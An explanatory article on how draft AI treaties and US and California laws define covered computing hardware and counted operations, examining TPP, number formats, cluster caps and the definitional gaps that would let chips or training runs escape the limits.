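# How AI treaty drafts define covered compute, and which chips and number formats the definitions miss

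## What a limit on AI computing has to count

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers find good values for them by training the model. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and there is so much of it that developers use accelerators, chips that do many identical arithmetic steps at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

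Several groups that consider the most advanced AI dangerous have drafted treaties that would limit AI computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the fullest drafts, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. Any such treaty has to define which chips it covers and what counts as one unit of computing. If the definition leaves out a type of chip, anyone may own any number of those chips without declaring them.

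### Why drafts limit computing

Computing can be counted before a model is trained. Limiting what the model can do would be more natural, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives several reasons computing appeals to regulators: training is impossible without it, it is easy to quantify, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars and need special hardware, so a threshold does not affect most academics and small companies.

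Training computation is only a rough proxy for danger and does not track every risk, so the same article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. As algorithms improve, developers also need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the number needed falls about threefold each year. The law article's estimate for language models is equivalent to doubling the available computing every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models every year, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms.

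### A total and a rate

All of these texts use two quantities with confusingly similar names. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a total that measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of hardware. A training limit caps the FLOP used to train any one model, while a capacity limit caps the FLOP/s of a chip or a linked set of chips.

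A treaty needs both. A training limit on its own is hard to check, since a person standing outside a data centre cannot see how many operations the chips inside have performed. A capacity limit on its own forbids no total at all: a slow cluster gets there in the end. Together they give inspectors something to calculate with:

time needed = forbidden total ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

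The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the figure that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. It also prohibits any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At peak speed, one H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ and would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data. At half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the run would take four years. Ten thousand H100s at the same half speed would finish it in under two and a half days.

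The small cluster is legal because it is slow, and somebody could notice it during the years it would need. But that calculation is reliable only if the definition counts all the relevant hardware. If an owner has sixteen H100s plus ten times as much capacity in devices the definition leaves out, and all of it can work on one model, the time needed falls from four years to a little over four months.

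### Counting one operation

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is one repeated step, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. By convention, the industry counts it as two operations, one multiplication and one addition.

A limit on computing speed is uncertain by a factor of two unless it specifies whether a multiply-accumulate, which is a multiplication followed by an addition, counts as one operation or two. The first chip rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had this problem. Issued in October 2022, it set a threshold in "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, without defining an operation. A commenter objected that the industry had no consistent definition either. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS conceded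 the ambiguity and tied its count to the multiply-accumulate. Its unit, the MacTOPS, is one trillion multiply-accumulates per second at the chip's theoretical peak.

### Number formats, from 32 bits to 4

The "floating-point" in FLOP describes how a chip stores a number. As in scientific notation, some bits hold the significant digits and others hold an exponent that places the decimal point, while one bit holds the sign. FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps about seven decimal digits, and FP16 keeps about three. With only 8 bits, designers have to trade range against precision. Nvidia (2022) built two FP8 formats into the H100, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 for digits, the other with 5 and 2. The second can represent larger and smaller numbers, but with wider gaps between them. FP4 can represent at most sixteen values.

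Integer formats have no exponent. INT8 stores one of 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, and software keeps a separate scale factor to convert them back into the values they represent. An INT8 multiplication is technically not a floating-point operation, although it can serve the same purpose in a model.

Moving a model to a shorter format is called quantization. It keeps every number in the model but stores each with less precision (Qualcomm, 2025). Models still work surprisingly well afterward, partly because each result is a sum of many products whose rounding errors tend to cancel, and partly because the hardware can keep the running sum in a longer format than the inputs. The H100, for example, multiplies in FP8 and adds in FP16 or FP32. Chip makers have added support for shorter formats. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), a survey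 of commercial AI hardware, reports FP4 support in recent GPUs from both AMD and Nvidia, and 2-bit arithmetic in IBM's NorthPole chip.

Chips can process numbers faster when each number has fewer bits. When the inputs are half as long, the same memory and wiring can carry twice as many per second. The multiplier circuits are also smaller, because a multiplier combines every digit bit of one number with every digit bit of the other, so the designer can fit more of them into the same area. Nvidia says that FP8 on the H100 needs half the storage of the 16-bit formats and has twice the throughput. This speedup depends on the chip having circuits for the shorter format. Nvidia lists no FP8 rate for the A100, the H100's predecessor, but lists an INT8 rate that is twice the FP16 rate.

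This changes the calculation above. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed need four years to perform 10²⁴ operations in FP16, but only two in FP8 if the rule counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

### Dense and sparse rates

Anything times zero is zero, so a chip can skip those multiplications if the positions of the zeros are known in advance. The H100 does this when the zeros in a model's parameters follow a regular pattern, and Nvidia then quotes twice the normal speed. This doubled figure, called the sparse rate, includes the skipped multiplications. The dense rate is the speed when the chip performs every multiplication.

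Data sheets do not always put the dense rate first. Nvidia's current product page lists the H100 SXM, the version for large servers, at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second, with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which describes the chips in its cluster, the asterisk means "with sparsity" and the dense values are half. Qualcomm usually quotes dense rates, so a direct comparison of the two companies' headline numbers may be off by a factor of two.

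### Total Processing Performance

A measure of chips has to cope with all of this: the two operations in a multiply-accumulate, the choice of format and the skipped zeros. BIS's answer, which replaced the ambiguous line in TOPS, is Total Processing Performance (TPP), and treaty drafters have borrowed it. In the draft treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the extinction risk, the formula reads:

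TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length of the multiply input

The H100's dense FP16 rate is 990 trillion operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Multiplying 495 × 2 × 16 gives 15,840, the draft's value for one H100-equivalent. In FP8 the chip performs 990 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and 990 × 2 × 8 is also 15,840. The draft multiplies by bit length so that the score stays the same when a chip runs twice as fast on half the bits. A manufacturer therefore cannot change such a chip's score much by quoting a different format.

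With the less rounded rates that Lockwood lists in technical notes on the H100 and H200, the products differ by a hair. Those rates also show where the constancy stops:

| H100 format | Bit length | Dense rate (trillion operations/s) | Dense rate × bit length | Same product with the sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, matrix units | 64 | 66.9 | 4,282 | none listed |
| FP32, general units | 32 | 66.9 | 2,141 | none listed |
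| FP16, matrix units | 16 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 31,662 |
| FP8, matrix units | 8 | 1,978.9 | 15,831 | 31,662 |
| INT8, matrix units | 8 | 1,978.9 | 15,831 | 31,662 |

The H100 has separate circuits for multiplying whole matrices that are far faster than its general-purpose units. A definition that measured the chip in ordinary FP32 would give it less than a seventh of its score. Counting sparse rates, which the word "non-sparse" in the formula excludes, would double the score. The definition therefore has to specify which circuits and which rate count.

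(One coincidence in the draft can trip a reader up. The number 15,840 occurs there twice: as the TPP of a single H100, which is 990 × 16 bits, and as the speed in trillions of FLOP/s of sixteen H100s, which is 990 × 16 chips. In TPP, sixteen H100s come to 253,440.)

### Three ways to miss hardware

A definition of covered computing puts a device through a series of tests, and the device can drop out at any of them.

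A chip may fall outside a definition because it does not belong to the listed class. The draft on If Anyone Builds It covers "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", and a graphics card designed for games does not obviously fit, however well it trains models. The drafters add that the term "may" include hardware that people can effectively repurpose, so the card's coverage would depend on how "effectively" is interpreted. A closed list of device types has the same weakness. Reuther and colleagues sort the chips in their survey into GPUs, tensor processors, "manycore" designs, CPUs, reprogrammable chips and analog ones, so a text that named only GPUs and TPUs would leave out much of the market. A chip outside the intended class may be excluded even if it meets the performance threshold. When a commenter asked BIS about router and switch components that met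 the threshold in the 2022 rule, the agency answered that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment.

A definition can also miss a device that belongs to the covered class if the device's arithmetic is not a counted operation. Read literally, a cap on floating-point operations would count nothing on a chip that computes only in integers. That would be odd, since the table lists the H100 as running INT8 at exactly the same speed as FP8. Analog chips, which represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, are even harder to cover. They may have no multiply-accumulate operations to count in the ordinary sense, and no obvious bit length to multiply by.

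Finally, a device can pass both tests and score below the threshold even though it is useful for AI. TPP measures only arithmetic, but recent chatbots and image generators also depend heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, as Reuther and colleagues note. Lockwood describes Nvidia's H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same TPP and will run many large models faster. US regulators have since added a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP, in the January 2026 rule that eased exports of the H200 to China, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A training limit can fail in the same way. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run a third of the forbidden size will produce next year what the forbidden run would produce today.

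Each kind of gap in a definition needs a different fix. If the definition leaves out a class of devices, it needs a broader description of devices. If it leaves out a type of arithmetic, it needs a rule for counting that arithmetic. If a chip's score is too low for the chip to be covered, the definition needs a lower threshold or a second measure. Lowering the threshold does not help with a chip whose operations count as zero.

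A gap in the definition is a different problem from concealment. If a company hides a hundred H100s in a warehouse, the definition still covers the chips and the company is in breach. Scher and colleagues list ways to find such chips, including supply-chain tracking, monitoring of power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. These methods are of little use against a gap in the wording, because an inspector who finds a warehouse full of devices outside the definition has found no violation.

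## The MIRI draft agreement: 16 H100-equivalents and a 28-nanometre floor

Under the MIRI draft, whether that inspector has found a violation depends on Article II, where half a dozen of the twenty definitions determine which hardware a country must declare. Later articles rely on these definitions: Article IV limits training, Article V requires countries to move large groups of chips into monitored facilities, Article VI provides for tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and Article VII lets inspectors check what the declared chips are doing.

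Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers best guesses, so a flaw in the wording does not refute their plan. Negotiators would still have to fix such flaws before an inspector could use the text, and some would be much easier to fix than others.

### From a chip to a covered cluster

The draft agreement defines AI chips as a subset of advanced computer chips. An advanced computer chip is any integrated circuit made with a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre node, which entered mass production around 2011. AI chips are the ones designed primarily for AI. The examples include GPUs, TPUs and NPUs (neural processing units, the small accelerators in many phones and laptops), and a bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex.

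Scher and colleagues now put the H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 15,824 TPP. That is 0.1 per cent below the rounder figures in Article II of the sister draft, *If Anyone Builds It*.

A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips, or a "networked cluster", with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their separate chassis exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has linked them to work on a job together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. But total bandwidth grows with the number of machines, and the definition doesn't specify whether a connection through the public internet counts as bandwidth between them. If it does, thirty computers with a one-gigabit-per-second connection each would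 exceed the threshold.

The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building. It is unclear whether two such servers, with exactly 16 H100s, are covered, because a covered cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, while Article V exempts sets of chips with less than 16. Changing one word would fix this, but the case matters because two eight-GPU servers are probably one of the most natural purchases for anyone who wants to stay at the limit.

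Article V also bars owners from splitting up a covered cluster so that it no longer counts as covered, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Countries have 120 days to find their covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities.

### Three limits on training

The draft requires advance approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and bans runs above 10²⁴ and post-training above 10²³. Post-training normally means further training after a model's main run, for example to make it follow instructions. In the draft it also includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are available for anyone to download, and although a treaty cannot take those back, it can forbid people to modify them heavily.

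MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. It describes the draft's limits as a bet that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to produce a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist before the treaty, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even if somebody illegally improves the algorithms afterwards.

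"Scaling laws" describe how a model's prediction error falls as training computation grows, but they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. It is also hard to infer what a model will be able to do from its prediction error. The team therefore set the ban's threshold conservatively, at the size of a training run that costs around a million dollars. They do not consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but they prefer to stop early because they cannot tell how far away the danger is.

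### Why sixteen chips

The cap of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster follows from the limits on training. In the notes on Article V at If Anyone Builds It, the drafters assume FP8 arithmetic at half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The drafters accept that a cluster this size could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, because small runs seem to pose little risk. They expect the two years needed to reach 10²⁴ to deter people from trying.

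The drafters also wanted to leave ordinary users alone. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the agreement from May 2026, compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. It puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

Small clusters are hard to find, which is a reason to set a higher threshold. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, one with 1,000 may or may not be, and below 100 the search becomes difficult. MIRI concedes that a cluster of sixteen "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest, down to sixteen, would take until the second year, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V, as that deadline has no exception for small clusters.

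Sixteen H100s running at half speed in FP16 would need about 2,000 years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is on the scale of the largest runs. But the draft also prohibits runs five hundred times smaller, and the drafters expect better algorithms to make small clusters more useful. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls from sixteen H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. By the treaty's first review conference, after three years, it would be 0.6 of an H100, or a handful of consumer PCs.

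The ban on algorithm research is supposed to prevent this, and the cap depends heavily on it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that the trend may also be steeper than threefold. The drafters already mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower cap. According to a footnote in the sister draft, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats that limit as clearly safe.

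### A device made on an older process

Under the draft's definitions, an accelerator built on a 40-nanometre process is not an AI chip, however fast it is. AI chips are a subset of advanced computer chips, and a 40-nanometre device does not qualify as an advanced computer chip. This matters in practice because photonic chips, which compute with light, often come from older production lines.

In the commentary, however, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that they rely instead on a cluster's total capacity. A cluster's owner must accept monitoring if the cluster exceeds the threshold and its chips could be configured to train or run AI.

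The cluster definition partly supports the commentary. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and the sentence that explains networked clusters refers to "chips" without specifying a process node. If a networked cluster could contain only AI chips, the words "or networked cluster" would add nothing, because the definition already covers any set of AI chips. The examples also include "Every supercomputer", and some supercomputers consist of ordinary processors. A hall of 40-nanometre accelerators is therefore probably a covered cluster, as long as their speed can be expressed in TPP.

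The articles that set countries' obligations for such a cluster leave gaps. Article V requires a declared facility but subjects "these AI chips" to monitoring, and the register that countries update every 90 days lists the AI chips in each cluster. Article VI requires tracking of the production and sale of AI chips, and its rule on exporting other advanced chips to countries outside the treaty does not apply to a 40-nanometre device. The accelerators would therefore be in a declared facility but missing from the register, and the manufacturer could sell more of them abroad without reporting the sales.

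Article VII covers hardware that the draft excludes elsewhere. It provides for verifying total chip usage at declared clusters and requires owners to switch off "AI hardware" that inspectors cannot verify. That term means all hardware for training and running AI, with no floor.

The broad reading is better for declaring a cluster, but the 28-nanometre floor applies to production and export, because those articles rely on the defined terms and the commentary is not part of the agreement. A government that did not want to count such devices would cite the articles. The notes on Article II do not explain the choice of 28 nanometres. Presumably the floor is meant to keep the huge trade in simple chips for cars and appliances out of the export rules, which would be a sensible aim.

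The broad reading has its own problem, because it lets any chips in the same place form a covered cluster, including the PCs in an office. By MIRI's comparison, sixteen H100s equal between 48 and 160 consumer machines, so a gaming café with 160 good PCs would have to register with an international authority. The drafters plainly do not intend this. They could exempt such places, but they would then need the distinction between AI chips and other chips that they had hoped to avoid.

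Training a forbidden model on 40-nanometre chips would still be illegal. The training limits apply to "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters by learning or search, and Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means". The gap is in the declarations and inspections that would reveal such training to other countries.

### "Equivalent" and "effective"

For the training limits, a developer counts either the "equivalent operations" in FP16 or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The draft has no rule for working out the equivalent. The obvious one is to weight each operation by its bit length, as TPP does:

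counted FLOP = operations × the larger of 1 and (bit length ÷ 16)

An FP32 operation counts as two. An FP8 operation would count as a half, but the rule uses the raw total when that is higher, so the operation counts as one. The rule is cautious because a developer cannot reduce the count by switching to a shorter format.

But "equivalent" could also mean that one FP32 operation counts as the number of FP16 operations the same chip could have performed in the same time. An FP32 operation on the H100's general-purpose units would then count as nearly fifteen FP16 operations, because the chip's matrix units are that much faster in FP16. A developer running such operations up to the limit under the bit-length rule would reach about seven times the limit under this one.

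The definition of "floating-point operations" is based on the number of mathematical operations in any format, so training in INT8 presumably counts. It leaves open whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two, which the TPP formula settles only for hardware. MIRI lists ambiguities in FLOP accounting among the weaknesses of its approach and asks for more work on them.

The draft defines a covered cluster by its "aggregate effective computing capacity". "Effective" might mean the speed that chips achieve in practice. Slow connections between chips reduce that speed, so the owner of twenty poorly connected H100s could claim an effective total under sixteen. But a later sentence bases the total on the sum of each chip's TPP, a peak rate that slow connections don't affect. If that sentence governs, "effective" adds nothing to the definition and the drafters could delete it.

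The draft does not specify which number format to use when a chip's TPP differs between formats. The H100's TPP in ordinary FP32 is less than a seventh of its TPP in FP16. The draft also gives the cap as 15,824 trillion FLOP/s "or" 253,184 TPP, but these are equivalent only at 16 bits. A chip with no FP16 circuits scores zero if its owner measures it in FP16 operations, but could have a high TPP in another format. For training, the draft settles this kind of choice with "whichever is higher", but it does not repeat the phrase for hardware.

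### How long a cluster at the cap needs

The hardware cap weights operations by bit length, but the training limit counts each operation in a format of 16 bits or fewer as one. A cluster can therefore reach the training limit sooner at the same TPP by using a shorter format.

With the rounder figures, sixteen H100-equivalents come to 253,440 TPP. Dividing by the bit length gives the speed:

operations per second at the cap = 253,440 trillion ÷ bit length

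At 16 bits, 16 H100s can perform 15,840 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 7,920 trillion per second, 10²⁴ operations take 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years (1,461 days). Each halving of the bit length doubles the speed and halves the time.

| Bit length | Operations per second at half speed | Days to 10²² (monitoring) | Days to 10²³ (post-training ban) | Days to 10²⁴ (training ban) |
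|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.92 × 10¹⁵ | 14.6 | 146 | 1,461 (4 years) |
| 8 | 1.58 × 10¹⁶ | 7.3 | 73 | 731 (2 years) |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 | 37 | 365 (1 year) |

The 8-bit row matches the drafters' figures of 7.3 days and two years. Sixteen H100s could not match the figures in the 4-bit row, because the H100 has no fast 4-bit arithmetic. Newer chips with the same combined TPP could, if their speed doubles again from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic.

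MIRI's argument for a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents relies on a training run taking 730 days, which would be unprecedentedly long and might therefore be detected. 4-bit chips weaken this argument because they would finish the same run in a year, leaving half as much time to detect it.

The post-training column is more worrying. Scher and colleagues tabulate how long clusters of different sizes need to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not 10²³, the post-training limit. Someone with sixteen H100s can download a strong existing model and pass that limit in 73 days with FP8, without ever owning a cluster that must be declared. With chips that support 4-bit formats, it takes little more than a month. The cap on cluster size offers hardly any protection here, so the treaty would depend on informants and intelligence to detect violations.

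How much the shorter times matter depends on how useful a 4-bit operation is in training. If rounding errors make it only a quarter as useful as a 16-bit one, a year of 4-bit training achieves as much as a year of FP16 training on the same hardware, and TPP weights the hardware correctly. If it is nearly as useful as a 16-bit one, the cap allows almost four times as much training in the same period, and the raw count is the better measure. The draft uses TPP for chips and the raw count for training runs.

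The drafters could make the two consistent by adding "whichever is higher" to the hardware cap as well. A cluster would then be covered if it exceeded 253,440 TPP or 15,840 trillion operations per second in any format, and reaching 10²⁴ operations would take at least four years at half speed in every row of the table. But sixteen H100s perform 31,680 trillion FP8 operations per second, so the new rule would allow only eight, a number the drafters have already named as a possible revision.

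### The memory test of April 2026

The definition has had one substantial revision. On 9 April 2026, MIRI's team published *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* and added a memory test. A cluster is now also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

The worry was distributed training, in which someone spreads one run over many small clusters in different places. To judge the threat, the team built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger distributed runs than anyone has tried. MIRI calls the problem a loophole, although the old wording arguably covered it already, since chips linked to work together are one cluster wherever they are. In practice, though, an inspector visiting any one site would have seen no more than sixteen H100-equivalents, and so nothing to register.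 A memory limit lets inspectors identify a site that has little computing speed but enough memory for a very large model. The team has kept working on the subject, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a July workshop includes one on how far distributed training threatens controls on computing, with suggested countermeasures.

The test also partly corrects a weakness of TPP, which doesn't measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of H200s exceeds the limit at the tenth chip instead of the seventeenth.

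The new wording is loose, though. The definition refers to "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", but an H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. The memory limit becomes clear only in a later sentence, which gives a figure of 1,280 gigabytes. The announcement also describes a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type that data-centre accelerators use, while the treaty text covers accelerator memory in general. Consumer graphics cards generally use another type, so whether their memory counts depends on which term applies. The sister draft at If Anyone Builds It has no memory test.

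### Who can change the definitions

Scher and colleagues expect the text to need changes and provide several ways to make them. Annexes would supply missing detail, and bracketed notes mark where the draft needs one on AI chips and another on chip-making equipment. Neither "FP16-equivalent" nor "effective" has such a note, so negotiators working from the draft might not realise that these terms also need more detail.

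After the treaty enters into force, its expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can revise technical definitions. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, oversees the agency, and either country can veto a change. Fundamental revisions need a formal amendment, which the council must approve unanimously.

Under an emergency procedure, the Director-General of the Technical Body can also immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This would work well if 4-bit training turned out to be more effective than expected, because the Director-General could cut the cap from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight the same day. But the power does not obviously extend to the definitions themselves.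 A smaller cap would not make a 40-nanometre device count as an AI chip, and removing the 28-nanometre floor would have to go through the ordinary procedure.

Scher and colleagues regard the consensus requirement as a strength, since it makes the rules hard to relax under short-term pressure. But it makes the rules just as hard to extend, because if a new kind of accelerator came mainly from American or Chinese factories, the government with the most to lose from covering it could veto the change.

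The drafters' remaining answer is to slow hardware progress through Article VIII, which restricts research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips and into the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. If this worked, a definition written for the chips of 2025 would go out of date slowly. It would not address 4-bit circuits, which are already on sale. The design restriction applies only to "AI chips", so it does not cover an accelerator below the floor, although the manufacturing restriction might, because it uses the wider phrase "AI-relevant chips". Consumer hardware is not covered for now, but Scher and colleagues say the treaty might later restrict research on consumer devices that train AI efficiently.

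Article VII allows the Technical Body to restrict chips' speed and numerical precision, which could rule out 4-bit training. But this power applies only in declared facilities, and a cluster of fifteen H100-equivalents does not have to be in one.

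## Which operations count in other treaty proposals and in existing laws

Under the MIRI draft, developers training in an unfamiliar number format count FP16-equivalent operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. Most other treaty proposals set their limits in "FLOP" and explain the term briefly or not at all. Existing laws are worded more carefully, but they differ on whether integer operations count.

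A rule that counts only floating-point operations could miss most of a training run in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. Developers use INT8 mainly to run finished models, and training in it is less established, but the H100 handles INT8 exactly as fast as FP8, so hardware speed is no obstacle. Some steps, such as the small updates to the parameters, would probably stay in floating point. If those steps made up one per cent of all operations, the run would not reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP until it had performed 10²⁷ operations in total.

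### A cap in 32-bit operations

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a short treaty with two thresholds. Above 10²¹ FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", developers must show that they follow safety rules. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", nobody may develop or use a model. Article I defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations" and has no rule for converting operations in other formats.

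Hardly anyone now trains a large model entirely in FP32. Read literally, the definition excludes every 16-bit multiplication, which is most of the work in the models the treaty was meant to stop. It may still count the additions, because chips often add 16-bit products into a 32-bit running sum. In that case, half the operations count. Even fewer count in an INT8 run, because the chip normally keeps the running sum as an integer too, so only the one per cent of operations done in floating point count.

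No negotiator would intend this, so an agency would probably treat the 32-bit operation as a unit and convert everything else into it. The result depends on how it converts:

- If every operation counts as one, the cap is 10²⁴ in any format.
- Weighting by bit length, as TPP does, allows 2 × 10²⁴ operations in FP16 and 4 × 10²⁴ in INT8.
- Weighting by the speed of an H100, which is nearly fifteen times faster in FP16 than in ordinary FP32, allows about 1.5 × 10²⁵ in FP16 and 3 × 10²⁵ in INT8.

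A 16-bit run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the size Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, would be illegal under the first two methods but legal under the third. So this treaty and the MIRI draft may ban different models, even though both ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Miotti expected the thresholds to need lowering and provided for a yearly conference in Geneva to review them and a future agency that could adjust them. The text doesn't expressly give either body power over the definition of FLOP. But it separately prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use, so a superintelligence trained with integer operations would still be illegal.

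The treaty defines covered devices much more broadly than covered arithmetic. "Advanced hardware" means any powerful chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold, whatever its process node and whether or not it was designed for AI. One H100 running in ordinary FP32 would pass 10²¹ operations in 173 days. Most accelerators therefore qualify, including the 40-nanometre ones that the MIRI draft leaves out. But governments have to declare only "large concentrations" of this hardware, and the treaty gives no figure for "large".

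### Leaving the unit to a standards body

Other proposals postpone the choice of which operations to count. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which a system may run. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In a footnote to the chapter *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, he suggests standardising on FP16 and adds that somebody still has to establish conversion factors.

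The same footnote mentions a more basic unit, the logic gate. Every multiplication consists of many AND, OR and NOT operations, so counting those would in principle put all digital formats on one scale. Aguirre sets the idea aside because chip makers don't publish such figures. Gate counts would also weight formats quite differently from bit length. A simple multiplier needs one AND gate for each pair of digit bits. Counting the implied leading digit in floating-point formats, that is 121 gates for FP16, 64 for INT8 and 16 for the more precise of the H100's two FP8 formats. TPP counts an INT8 or FP8 multiplication as half an FP16 one. By gate count, ignoring the circuits for exponents and addition, INT8 would still count as about half, but FP8 would count as about an eighth.

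In the essay's chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes that operators report clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which he equates very roughly with 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. These two chip counts correspond to different number formats. The first is right for dense FP16. The second requires each B200 to perform 10,000 trillion operations per second, which is about its speed in FP4. Reaching the threshold in dense FP16 would take more than 400 B200s.

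The *Appendixes* to the essay define more precisely which computations belong in the total. They trace back from a finished model and count any digital computation if a different result could have changed the model's output. This includes data preparation, fine-tuning and, if the developer trained the model on text from a larger model, the larger model's training. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input.

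An INT8 run falls within this definition because its multiplications are digital computations that affect the result. The appendix expresses the total "in FLOP or other units" but doesn't specify how to convert between them. Aguirre proposes that a standards organisation set the conversion, first the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and later an international body. That is probably the right kind of institution for the job, but the cap's numerical limit won't have an exact unit until the conversion is set.

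*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above an agreed size. It counts compute in FLOP but doesn't specify a number format. A governance body would define the thresholds, and an expert panel would revise them regularly as algorithms improve.

Some of the controls proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the definition of counted operations into the devices themselves. One is a tamper-proof cap: a chip or an attached security module counts operations and halts the work when the total reaches the limit. Another gives each chip a budget of operations, after which its owner needs a new licence. A court can decide that "floating-point" in a treaty was meant to include integers, but a counter wired only to the floating-point circuits would still miss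 integer operations. If the counter is in firmware, the software built into a device, the manufacturer can correct it with an update. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have the governance body certify the hardware designs and authorise such updates, so it would have to decide whether integer operations count before it certified the first chip.

For deciding which chips to register, they suggest benchmarks such as MLPerf, a set of standard AI tasks that companies use to compare hardware. This avoids the problem of number formats because MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, whatever arithmetic it uses. But the result also depends on software, so a chip with immature software may score poorly, stay off the register and become much faster a year later.

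*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies more heavily on institutions. It begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, and Aguirre describes the plan as sending all frontier development through a single international entity. Everyone outside that entity would still need to know what training is permitted, and if the limit is a number of operations, there would have to be a rule on whether integer operations count.

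### "Integer or floating-point operations"

A US executive order and a California law both count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, signed that September, uses the same phrase and threshold to define a frontier model.

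Under this wording, the INT8 run counts in full and every format has the same weight. If anything, the wording is slightly too broad, because read literally it also covers the integer operations that processors use to compute memory addresses and keep track of loops. These should add little to the total on accelerators that spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices.

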